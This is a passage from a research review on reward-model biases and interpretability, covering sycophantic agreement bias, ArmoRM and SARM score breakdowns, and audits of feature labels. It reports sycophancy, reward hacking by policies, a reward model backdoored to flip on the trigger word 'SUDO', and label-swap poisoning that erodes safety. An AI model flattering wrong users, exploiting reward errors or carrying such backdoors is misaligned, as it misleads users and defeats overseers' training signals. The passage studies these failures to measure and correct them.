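Agreement is harder to judge as a bias than length or hedging, because users are often right. A reward model has an agreement bias if it scores a reply higher for agreeing with the user, whether or not the user is right. The GPT-J reward model seemed to have this bias, because it gave much higher scores to replies that told the user "You're right", but Riggs and Brinkmann tested this on only a few questions.

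In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), on which most later work builds, Sharma and colleagues tested five leading AI assistants on a range of writing tasks and found sycophancy in all of them. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they also found that human preference data tended to favour replies that matched the user's views over accurate ones, and concluded that these preferences probably explain part of the sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* cites the same study for the finding that reward models often score agreement with the user above a correct reply.

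*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* suggests that the score mixes people's dissatisfaction with wrong content and their discomfort at replies they find socially unpleasant. A reward model trained on choices made for either reason may learn to avoid both kinds of reply.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured bias towards agreement in public reward models. For each request that contained a user's misconception, the researchers sampled 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the replies with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the requests. On those requests, the scores would train a policy to repeat the user's mistake.

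### Wrong suggestions and five reward models

*One Bias After Another* tested whether a user's opinion can overturn a reward model's correct judgment. The researchers had each reward model score the possible answers to multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. For each model, they kept only the questions on which the correct answer scored highest, because deferring to the user might be reasonable on the others. Then they added a guess to the user's message, in the form "I think the answer is X", and scored the answers again.

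Three of the five reward models belong to Skywork's V2 series, including Skywork-Llama-8B, discussed earlier as Skywork-V2-8B. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and scores barely above chance on RewardBench 2. The last column below is the second rate minus the first.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user | Difference in points |
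|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best of the five preferred the user's wrong answer on nearly a quarter of the questions it had just answered correctly.

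The second column helps separate a bias toward agreement from instability. If agreement only added a fixed bonus to the answer the user named, every model would agree with a correct user 100% of the time, because the correct answer already scored highest. The AllenAI model fits this pattern. The DeBERTa model ranked another answer above the correct one in about 40% of cases, even though the user had endorsed the correct one. Adding a sentence to the request seems to scramble its ranking, so some of its agreement with wrong users may come from instability. The filter also lets in lucky guesses, because a model choosing at random among four answers gets a quarter of the questions right.

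If a reward model adds a fixed bonus for agreeing with the user, a wrong suggestion outscores the correct answer whenever the bonus is larger than the correct answer's original lead. The rate of agreement with wrong users then depends partly on the size of those leads. This might explain why Skywork-Llama-8B agreed with wrong users on 51.0% of the mathematics problems but on only 11.7% of the questions in PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge benchmark. Comparing the leads on the two benchmarks would test this explanation.

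A reward model might also favour any answer that repeats words from the request. To rule this out, researchers could add a condition in which the user mentions the wrong answer without endorsing it.

### Why removing one direction failed

The researchers next tried to remove the bias by projection, which deletes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. To find the direction, they took the average last-layer activation for replies that agreed with the user's suggestion and subtracted the average for replies that disagreed. If p is this direction, scaled to length 1, removing it changes the score from w·h to

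w·h − (w·p)(p·h)

The size of the correction depends only on p·h, which measures how strongly a reply registers as agreement, so whether the user is right matters only if it changes p·h. The replies used to find p contrasted agreement with disagreement, so the correction will probably penalise all agreement, including agreement with users who are right.

The results support this. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, agreement with wrong users fell from 44% to 38%, while agreement with right users fell from 51% to 27%. The AllenAI model had the largest losses. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, its agreement fell from 50.0% to 36.2% with wrong users and from 82.6% to 37.2% with right users. On mathematics problems, its agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, so the direction may also have carried information that helped the model recognise correct answers.

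The drop in agreement with right users is weaker evidence against the correction than it appears. It was measured on questions that the model had got wrong unaided, unlike the second column of the table above. On those questions, a reward model that ignored the user would return to its own wrong answer and never agree with a right user, so any correction that removed the user's influence would lower this figure. The smaller drop, in agreement with wrong users, is more informative. Most of that agreement remained, so the user's opinion must affect the score in ways that this one direction doesn't capture.

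*One Bias After Another* classes agreement with the user as a complex bias and concludes that it is entangled with useful signals. It classes length, hedging and the position of an answer as simple biases, because removing one or a few directions largely corrects them. The entanglement may come from training. If users are usually right, a reward model that can't check an answer will predict the preference labels better by treating the user's opinion as evidence. The same rule would produce sycophancy when the user is wrong.

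A single "sycophancy feature" would need to be active when a reply agrees with a user who is wrong, but not when it agrees with a user who is right. To look for one, the researchers trained a linear classifier on last-layer activations to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Its AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for a classifier that separated long replies from short ones. The researchers take this as evidence that both kinds of agreement share one direction.

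The comparison with length isn't quite fair. Telling long replies from short ones is like telling agreement from disagreement, which may be just as easy. Detecting sycophancy is like telling padding from useful detail, and length might look complex on that test too.

The classifier may also understate what the activations contain. It appears to have judged activations one at a time across many different questions, while a reward model only has to rank answers to the same question. Kirin's probes did better at ranking two replies than at labelling single ones. The five models' AUCs, which range from 0.491 for DeBERTa to 0.771 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, rise in the same order as the last column of the table. Five models are too few to prove much, but the match suggests that some of them represent whether the user is right and use this information in their scores.

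### An agreement direction in Skywork

Nadaf searched for an agreement direction in an earlier Skywork reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. For each of six concepts, Nadaf defined a direction as the average difference between activations on replies with more of the concept and replies with less. The table shows the cosine similarity between each direction and the reward head's weight vector w, and how much the score rose for each unit of the direction added to the activation.

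| Concept | Cosine with w | Rise in score per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

Agreement had the largest effect, and the score rose almost linearly as Nadaf added more of the direction. Nadaf calls this a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction, but at the last layer, where the library adds directions by default, even a random direction would produce a nearly straight line. The score there is w·h + b, so adding α units of any vector v changes it by α(w·v), apart from a slight bend caused by the rescaling step before the head. The rise in score is also about 2.9 times the cosine in every row, as expected if the two columns measure the same thing, so the experiment adds almost no information beyond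 the cosines.

In a separate test, the same reward model scored an honest correction above flattering agreement with a false claim. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards agreement in substance but penalises flattery, which would reconcile the two results. This may be true, but the test used only two pairs of responses. A reward model that scored corrections higher just 70% of the time would do so in both pairs about half the time. The reported effect size of −5.82 doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it is the average drop in score divided by the variation between pairs, so even two small drops would give a large value if they were similar in size.

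The other rows of the table suggest a simpler explanation. Hedging and confidence are opposites, yet both directions raise the score, with cosines of 0.261 and 0.245. Each direction can be split into a part that both share and a part that has opposite signs in the two. The shared part contributes 0.253 to each cosine, the average of the two, and the opposing part adds or subtracts only 0.008. Almost all of the apparent reward for confidence, and for hedging, therefore comes from what the two directions share.

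The common property could be anything that separates the "more" examples from the "less" examples across concepts, such as length, completeness or writing quality. If the agreement direction contains as much of this property as the other two, only about 0.09 of its cosine is left for agreement itself. Tests on actual replies support this reading for verbosity and confidence, the two concepts that can be compared. Both directions raised the score, but longer replies and more confident replies scored lower, although again in only two or three pairs each. ArmoRM, a second reward model that Nadaf tested, also had positive cosines for both hedging (0.080) and confidence (0.062).

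Researchers could check this by subtracting the part that all six directions share and measuring the cosines again. They could also build each direction from pairs that match in length and quality.

Nadaf proposes removing the agreement direction from the reward head as a possible repair. At the last layer, this is the same operation as the projection in *One Bias After Another*, because

(w − (w·p)p)·h = w·h − (w·p)(p·h)

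Subtracting p from the weights gives the same scores as subtracting it from the activations, so Nadaf's first suggested repair would probably have the same trouble with users who are right. Retraining the head, which Nadaf also suggests, might do better because it could rebalance the remaining features.

### Do length and agreement overlap?

Work by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, raises doubts about whether developers could correct length separately and leave agreement for later, as the division into simple and complex biases suggests. They trained a small network, the Auditor, to estimate from a reward model's last activation whether a high-scoring reply is genuinely good. Its bad examples came from a policy trained to exploit the reward model's errors. During ordinary RLHF, the Auditor's estimate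 scales down the score of any reply that looks like an exploit.

In the agreement experiments, the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, and the test measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised this rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate ended at 36.4%, and the policy's helpfulness score was almost the same, at 78.6 instead of 79.2. The Auditor multiplies the reward score by a number between 0 and 1, which moves it towards zero. But zero has no special meaning in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a suspicious reply can have a negative score, which the multiplication would raise.

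Some results suggest that different kinds of exploit are linked. A policy trained only to cheat on coding tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, although nothing rewarded it for agreeing, and an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped suppress others. ODIN, an earlier method for separating length from quality, reduced the rate of abandoned answers from 67.6% to 48.4%, but a plain penalty for moving away from the starting model also reduced it, to 53.8%. ODIN also lowered helpfulness by 12 points, so it may only have weakened the effect of training.

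Links of this kind could arise even without shared features. Every exploit has a high score by definition, so w·h must be large whichever feature produced it. Beigi and colleagues also chose the Auditor's bad examples by a general rule, under which each had to score above the reply that people preferred and differ from the rejected reply in an unusual direction. An Auditor that learned to spot high scores with unusual causes could recognise both kinds of exploit even if the reward model had separate features for length and agreement.

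These results are compatible with the finding that length is easy to remove, because the activations for the two kinds of exploit could lie close together and still differ clearly along one direction. If length and agreement share features, removing the length direction should also change how often a reward model agrees with wrong users. None of these studies reports that test, which would need only the probes and questions from *One Bias After Another*.

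Length and agreement may also be linked in the text of language models' replies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They warn that removing one bias can then strengthen another. For example, when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with scores from Skywork-V2-8B and a length penalty, its replies became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed.

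A simple correction that subtracts the estimated contribution of length from every score illustrates the mechanism. On the replies used to estimate it, the correction leaves the score's dependence on every other measured feature unchanged, so a test on those replies will look like a success. But the policy can no longer gain by writing more, so it moves towards replies that score well for other reasons, and nobody has tested the correction on those replies. Here the optimization pressure moved from length to confidence, and under a different reward model it might move to agreement.

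### Agreement features before preference training

All the reward models above started from pretrained language models, which may already have had features for agreement. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) looked for such features in three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They had each model answer 1,400 requests twice, once instructed to be sycophantic and once instructed to be independent. The requests included bad plans, false premises, unfair accusations and harmful requests. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to pick the one feature whose activation differed most, on average, between the two kinds of answer.

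This feature was among the 50 largest differences in 47.7% of the pairs in the smallest model and 78.0% in the largest. Adding its direction to the smallest model's activations made 87.7% of independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 57.4% of sycophantic answers independent.

A feature that can control sycophancy therefore exists before a developer trains the model on preference pairs. It may not represent agreement itself, because the researchers obtained the sycophantic answers by asking for them. The feature could represent playing a flatterer, much as the direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma ranked responses differently when Gemma played an evil character. The pretraining text may also include conversations with chatbots that were already sycophantic.

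The study doesn't show that a reward model would use the feature. A language model needs to represent flattery to write it, but a reward model could use the same feature to raise the score, lower it or do neither. Researchers could test this by training a reward model from one of these base models and ablating the feature at several points during training. If the feature raised the score by more as training went on, the reward model would be learning from the preference pairs to favour something it could already represent.

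Wang and colleagues also tested whether controlling the feature during training has side effects. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones while adding the feature's direction to the activations. This supplied some of the sycophancy, which left less for the weights to learn. After they removed the direction, the largest model's rate of sycophantic replies was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Subtracting the direction during training had the opposite effect at modest strengths.

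In all three models, reversing the sign of the chosen feature at small strengths changed sycophancy more than reversing random features. But at larger strengths in the largest model, reversing random features reduced sycophancy at least as much. A drop in sycophancy alone is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right feature.

Reducing sycophancy did not consistently make the models refuse more harmful requests, as it should have if sycophancy were one general tendency to please the user. On 296 such requests, the largest model refused only 1.7 points more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest refused 7.1 points less often, although its sycophancy had fallen by 43.0 points. This is surprising because the feature was chosen using seven kinds of request, including harmful ones, for which the sycophantic answer was to comply.

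The benefit appeared when the researchers added pressure to each harmful request, in a sentence that praised the model, expressed trust or threatened disappointment, and urged it to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic replies had reduced refusals by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points in the three models, from smallest to largest. Adding the feature's direction during training recovered about 95% of the loss in the largest model and more than half in the middle one. The smallest model's refusals ended up 9.8 points above their original level. These figures come from selected training runs, some exploratory, so they may overstate what a new run would achieve.

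The chosen feature seems to affect whether a model gives in to pressure more than whether it initially refuses a harmful request. The same may be true of a reward model. Lowering its weight on such a feature could make it less likely to reward responses that give in to an insistent user, without improving how it scores responses to requests that contain no pressure.

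## Reward models built to explain their scores

The reward models examined so far produce a single number, which researchers then try to break down. Some developers instead build reward models that provide a breakdown with every score. ArmoRM (2024) computes 19 scores with names such as honesty and verbosity, and adds them up with weights that depend on the request. SARM, which Zhang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, puts a sparse autoencoder in front of the reward head, so the score is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. In both models, the weighted parts add up exactly to the score, but the names given to the parts may be wrong.

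### ArmoRM: 19 named scores

Developers lose information when they turn ratings into preference pairs. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of replies rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. They therefore trained ArmoRM on the ratings themselves, which came from eight datasets and covered 19 qualities. Five of the qualities came from HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), five from UltraFeedback (including truthfulness and honesty) and five from a dataset of programming tasks. The other four are safety and three measures of overall quality.

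In the first stage of training, the researchers froze an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a linear layer that predicts the 19 ratings from the last activation. Each named score is therefore a linear probe, except that its output is used to compute the final score. In the second stage, they trained a small gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten datasets of preference pairs. This network takes the activation at the end of the request as input and gives each quality a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety can therefore count for more when a request invites a dangerous reply, and for less when someone asks for help with mathematics.

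Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity. A weighted sum of them would have favoured long replies, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

R = Σ gₖ (rₖ − λₖ r_verbosity)

Here rₖ is the score for quality k, gₖ is its weight for this request, and λₖ is a fixed penalty. Each λₖ was chosen so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. A correlation may return on other kinds of text.

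Wang and colleagues give a real example in the notes published with the model. The request is for synonyms of "beautiful", and the reply is a bare list of nine words. People rated the reply 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 on HelpSteer's five qualities, and ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. It got the order roughly right but underrated complexity and verbosity. The table shows the three qualities with the largest coefficients after the verbosity correction. Its coefficients and verbosity score are real, but the other two scores are invented to complete the sum.

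| Quality | Score | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.30 | 0.199 | 0.060 |
| Verbosity | 0.36 | −0.109 | −0.039 |
| Instruction following | 0.70 | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Total of these three | | | 0.076 |

The coefficients depend only on the request, so they are the same for every reply to it. A wordier list with a verbosity score 0.2 higher would have its reward lowered by about 0.022 by the verbosity term.

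The largest coefficient goes to the complexity of computer code, even though the question is about synonyms. Training allows this because the gate learns only which weights reproduce people's choices, so it will use the code-complexity output if that happens to help rank lists of words. That output was trained only on ratings of code, so nobody has established what it measures on a list of adjectives. A user who read the breakdown literally would be misled, even though every number in it is correct.

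On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters, according to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 86.4 to 97.3, and from difficult chat comparisons, where it rose from 65.1 to 76.8. ArmoRM was also trained on more data than the model it was built on, so its design may not explain the whole gain. Nadaf suspects the gate is why ArmoRM's preference forms earlier and less evenly across its layers than Skywork's.

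### SARM: a score made of features

ArmoRM needs expensive ratings for every quality it names, and someone has to choose those qualities in advance. SARM needs only ordinary preference pairs. To build SARM, Zhang and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They took activations only from the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features that describe the whole sentence rather than single words.

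They then discarded every layer above the middle, kept the autoencoder's encoder (the half that turns an activation into features), and attached a reward head to the features. The score is therefore the sum of the feature activations at the reply's last token, each multiplied by its weight in the head. This sum is exact because the head receives only the features, whereas an autoencoder added to a finished reward model gives only an approximation.

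Finally, they trained the head and the remaining layers on Skywork's preference pairs while holding the encoder fixed. To name the features, they ran the trained model on RM-Bench, a separate preference dataset, and had GPT-4o describe the texts that activated each one. The weights in this example are real, while the activations are invented:

| Feature and GPT-4o's label | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
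|---|---|---|---|
| 58353, calculations and programming | 500 | 0.00080 | 0.40 |
| 60427, ethical considerations | 200 | 0.00071 | 0.14 |
| 17289, harmful actions and advice | 100 | −0.00088 | −0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.45 |

A real breakdown is much longer, with 144 active features in the smaller version of SARM and 192 in the larger. It could probably be shorter, because when Zhang and colleagues limited the smaller version to 48 active features, its RewardBench 2 score fell only from 62.5 to 62.0.

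The features in SARM could change meaning during reward training even though the encoder was fixed, because the layers beneath it kept changing. Those layers could learn to activate an existing feature for a new reason if that reduced the loss. GPT-4o wrote the feature labels after training, which avoids part of this problem. But the evidence that sparse autoencoders find features with a single meaning comes from networks whose weights were not changing, so it does not automatically apply to SARM.

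The larger SARM did well on RewardBench 2 for its size:

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Overall score | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 | 72.5 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| SARM-4B | 4.3 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |

Skywork's model is the closest comparison because Skywork also developed the preference data that SARM used. SARM's lead is less than two points, and about 70% of it comes from Ties, one of the benchmark's six parts, which covers questions with several equally good answers. SARM scored slightly lower on safety and factual accuracy. When the researchers replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the overall score dropped to 68.4, so the features learned from web text help. Measuring how much the breakdown reduces accuracy would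 require training the same half of the network with an ordinary reward head, and Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

They also tested whether changing a weight changes the model's preferences in the expected way. Using the safety questions in RM-Bench, they found the feature most associated with preferred replies, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored RewardBench 2. Scores for the correct replies to safety questions rose, while all other scores stayed about the same.

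Part of this result is guaranteed, because raising a positive weight must raise the score of every reply in which the feature is active, whatever the feature represents. It is more informative that the scores of other replies barely changed, which means the feature is mostly inactive in them. However, this comparison group mixed unsafe replies to safety questions with replies to questions about mathematics and everything else, so a rise in the scores of the unsafe replies could have gone unnoticed. The feature may also respond to refusals rather than to safety. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, would distinguish the two, because a refusal sounds safe there but is the worse reply.

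### What would show that a label is true?

A feature's label is a claim about what activates the feature. Texts that activate it are weak evidence that the label is correct, as Riggs and Brinkmann found with features that supposedly responded to famous names.

Stronger evidence that a feature matches its label would come from pairs of replies that differ only in the named property. The feature's activation should differ between the replies in those pairs, but not in pairs that differ only in length, layout or a related quality. Without the second test, any feature that is more active in good replies could be labelled "honesty". To support a claim about what the reward model prefers, researchers also need to show that altering the feature changes the ranking in pairs that differ in the property and leaves other rankings unchanged.

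None of the studies in this section does all of this for any label. ArmoRM's verbosity score comes closest.

### An audit of ArmoRM's names

That evidence comes from an unreviewed audit that one person carried out in 2026, in four parts.

The first part tested whether the 19 scores measure different things. On 1,600 replies from HH-RLHF, 25 of the 171 pairs of scores had a rank correlation above 0.7, and helpfulness and correctness reached 0.94. The auditor concluded that ArmoRM has about five independent groups of scores. High correlations can be legitimate, since correct replies are usually more helpful, but they undermine the breakdown of the total into separate scores. If two scores almost always rise and fall together, the gate can shift weight from one to the other with hardly any effect on the total, so the preference data can't determine how to divide the weight between them.

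In the second part, the auditor trained probes to predict from the last activation whether each score was above its median. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 92%, which the auditor took as a sign that the model had learned something real for each score's name. This is very weak evidence, because every score is a linear function of that activation and training a probe only has to recover the weights. The auditor had first compressed the activations to 50 dimensions, which kept 79.8% of their variation. After that compression, probes for a random, meaningless direction would be expected to reach about 85% accuracy if the direction's values form a bell curve.

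The third part compared the weight vectors of the 19 scores. They were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap between them explained only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores correlated. The rest must come from the activations. If two properties usually appear together in replies, the activations will vary along both directions together, so two scores can correlate even when their weight vectors are perpendicular. The auditor attributes this to pretraining but did not test that explanation.

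The fourth part, which is the most useful, measured how often each score was higher for the preferred reply. It counted a score as valid if this happened at least 65% of the time and the gap was clear and statistically significant.

| Test pairs | Scores counted as valid |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 800 pairs | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench, 2,985 pairs | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2, 799 pairs that differ in overall quality | 18 of 19 |

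The audit's figures show that at least four scores beat chance on HH-RLHF, not just one as the auditor's summary states. With 800 pairs, anything above about 53.5% is better than chance. The 65% threshold is also strict for this dataset, on which fully trained reward models probably reach only the low seventies. The helpfulness score favoured the preferred reply only 42.9% of the time, but many HH-RLHF comparisons asked for the less harmful reply, and a reply that helps with a harmful request should lose those. The auditor used the first 800 rows, which would all be harmlessness comparisons if the dataset's files follow one another in alphabetical order.

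The good results on RewardBench also don't show that any one score measures the quality in its name, because 17 of the 19 scores all predict the same choices.

HelpSteer2 allowed a sharper test because people had rated each reply separately on five qualities. The auditor selected pairs in which one rating differed by at least two points and the other four by at most one. The matching ArmoRM score was higher for the reply people had rated higher on that quality in 95.0% of pairs for verbosity and 85.7% for complexity, though there were only 35 complexity pairs. For helpfulness, coherence and correctness, the figures were between 64.5% and 67.1%.

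The verbosity score therefore does track what people call verbosity. The evidence is weaker for the helpfulness score. On the pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, it reached 67%, while four scores with other names reached 71% to 72%. With 200 pairs the gap could be chance, but the results don't suggest that the helpfulness score specialises in helpfulness. The test is also easier than it looks, because ArmoRM was trained on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset that used the same five qualities as HelpSteer2.

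A more basic problem is that the auditor seems to have attached the wrong names to some of the remaining 14 scores. The audit reports results for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but none of these is in the list of 19 qualities that Wang and colleagues published with the model. The five HelpSteer names do match, so the results on targeted pairs are probably unaffected. But much of the audit's argument depends on the figures for "safety" and "readability", which may describe other outputs. Anyone with the model could check this by repeating the test with the published names.

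### Safety features tested through training data

*SAFER*, by Li and colleagues, tests features by using them to choose training data. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety, and then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. For each feature they added up its activation over all preferred replies (h⁺) and all rejected replies (h⁻), and computed

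s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated how closely the top features related to safety, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 that received a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

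The researchers then used the 32 features to give every preference pair a safety score, which is high if the preferred reply activates the "safe" features more, and the "unsafe" ones less, than the rejected reply. To corrupt the data, they swapped the labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained a new reward model. They compared this with swapping the labels on random pairs and on the pairs with the widest gap in reward. The table gives RewardBench results for the smaller model, which scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat before any labels were swapped.

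| Pairs swapped | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Widest reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Swapping about 500 of 102,000 pairs lowered safety by nine points, while chat scores did not change even with ten times as many swaps. The larger model showed the same pattern. Movva and colleagues did the reverse, restoring safety by swapping 1,000 pairs in LMArena. The result here confirms that a few well-chosen labels can determine how a reward model treats a whole category of requests.

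Cleaning the data had a smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger. Removing random pairs moved the smaller model's score by up to about a point in either direction, so a single gain could be luck. But feature-based removal beat random removal at all five rates in both models.

These experiments show that the 32 features, as a set, can be used to find pairs that matter for safety. They do not test any single label, and one label looks wrong. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, and rated it 5 for safety. Yet its s is +0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in preferred replies as in rejected ones. In a dataset where annotators preferred safe replies, a feature for promoting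 harm should be more active in the rejected ones. This feature more likely responds to replies that discuss such material in order to refuse or criticise it. The data selection still worked because it relied on the sign of s, not on GPT-4o's description.

It is also unclear how much the autoencoder's features contributed, because Li and colleagues do not report a comparison in which GPT-4o picks the pairs most relevant to safety without them.

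### When the wording changes and the meaning does not

A feature that represents a property of a reply's content should not change when the reply is reworded. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for features that do change. The paper counts a reversed ranking as instability only if the original ranking was correct and the rewording doesn't change which reply a person would prefer.

The researchers reversed rankings in three ways. First, they used the slope of the score to find the words it was most sensitive to, had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms or similar phrases, and repeated this until the ranking flipped. Second, they gave the better reply a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse reply a sentence calling it helpful and safe. Third, they used a reward model trained on sabotaged data, so that it reversed its preferences whenever the word "SUDO" appeared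 in the request.

Some of these changes may alter the meaning. A correct answer is arguably worse if it warns that it may be misleading. One published paraphrase begins sympathetic advice to someone who drinks to relax with "Wow", and a person might well score it lower for that. The first method also searches until it finds a reversal, so it can show that reversals exist but not how often ordinary rewording causes them.

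To detect reversals, the researchers averaged the autoencoder's features over each reply, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a small network to recognise pairs whose ranking had flipped. This worked much better than the same procedure with raw activations, even though the encoder computes its features from those activations and can't add information. The averaging may explain this, because a feature active on a single word still shows up in the average of the features, whereas averaging the raw activations can blur that word into the rest of the reply.

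They then corrected the scores either by suppressing the features that the altered texts activated unusually strongly or by training a small network to compute an adjustment for each reply. Neither method required retraining the reward model, and they report substantially fewer wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and invented facts, with little change on unaltered text.

The added sentences matter most for labels. GPT-4o could easily describe a feature as "helpful and safe content" when the feature really responds to statements that the reply is helpful and safe. Both descriptions would fit the texts that activate the feature and most preference pairs. Neither SARM's labels nor SAFER's were tested this way, although the test only requires adding a few sentences to existing replies.

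### Good reasoning, or just a finished answer?

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) shows how convincing a wrong feature label can be. The features come from a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rather than a reward model, but the researchers used rewards to find them. They collected the model's attempts at reasoning problems during reinforcement learning, split them into high-reward and low-reward groups, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations.

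A small subset of the features separated good attempts from bad ones very well, scoring 0.79 on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (perfect separation). The full set scored 0.005. Some of that difference is automatic, since the researchers chose the subset for its ability to separate the two groups. It would still have been natural to call the chosen features "features for sound reasoning".

The researchers then tried to separate the same good and bad attempts without looking inside the model. A simple classifier based on word frequencies achieved an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. Three facts about an attempt's form (its length, whether the reasoning section had ended, and whether the final answer was in a box) were enough for an AUC of 0.70. Of the good attempts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. The researchers conclude that most of the separation reflects whether the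 model had finished its solution. Two of the features had readable themes, symbolic mathematics and the language of procedures and evaluation, but the researchers do not claim that either isolates reasoning.

SARM's best-known positive feature may have the same problem. GPT-4o labelled feature 58353 "calculations and programming", and two of the three texts that Zhang and colleagues print for it end with a boxed answer. The third, a sentence about reusable code, is also an example for another feature, labelled "general advice". SARM reads its features only at the last token, so they can easily reflect how a reply ends. Even the examples for "ethical considerations" include a stock invitation to ask further questions.

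A direct check would measure feature 58353 on correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problems, each with and without a boxed final answer. If the feature's activation depends on the box and not on whether the mathematics is correct, SARM is rewarding answers that look finished, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to produce such answers whether or not the working is right.

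## Recovering the learned reward from a tuned policy

A policy trained on a reward model's scores may learn only some of what the scores reward, and it may also pick up other behaviors. Users interact with the policy, not the reward model, so developers have reason to ask which reward the policy has learned. Researchers have tried to recover this reward from the policy's activations, the probabilities it assigns to replies, and samples of its text.

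In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the learned reward from a tuned model's activations. They define a learned feedback pattern as a pattern in a model's activations that the model learns during RLHF and that helps it do well on the task it was tuned for. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, and its largest model had only 2 billion parameters, so its results are now mostly of historical interest, but a newer study could easily repeat the problems in its design.

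### A reward with a known value for every word

The main task used VADER, a list of words scored from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), where each score is the average of ten human ratings. The reward for a text was one fifth of the sum of its words' scores, limited to between −10 and 10. A text containing "loved" (2.9), "great" (3.1) and no other rated words would earn 1.2. Marks and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune three models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in ways that earned this reward. Because every rated word has a known score, anyone can check a recovered reward against the list.

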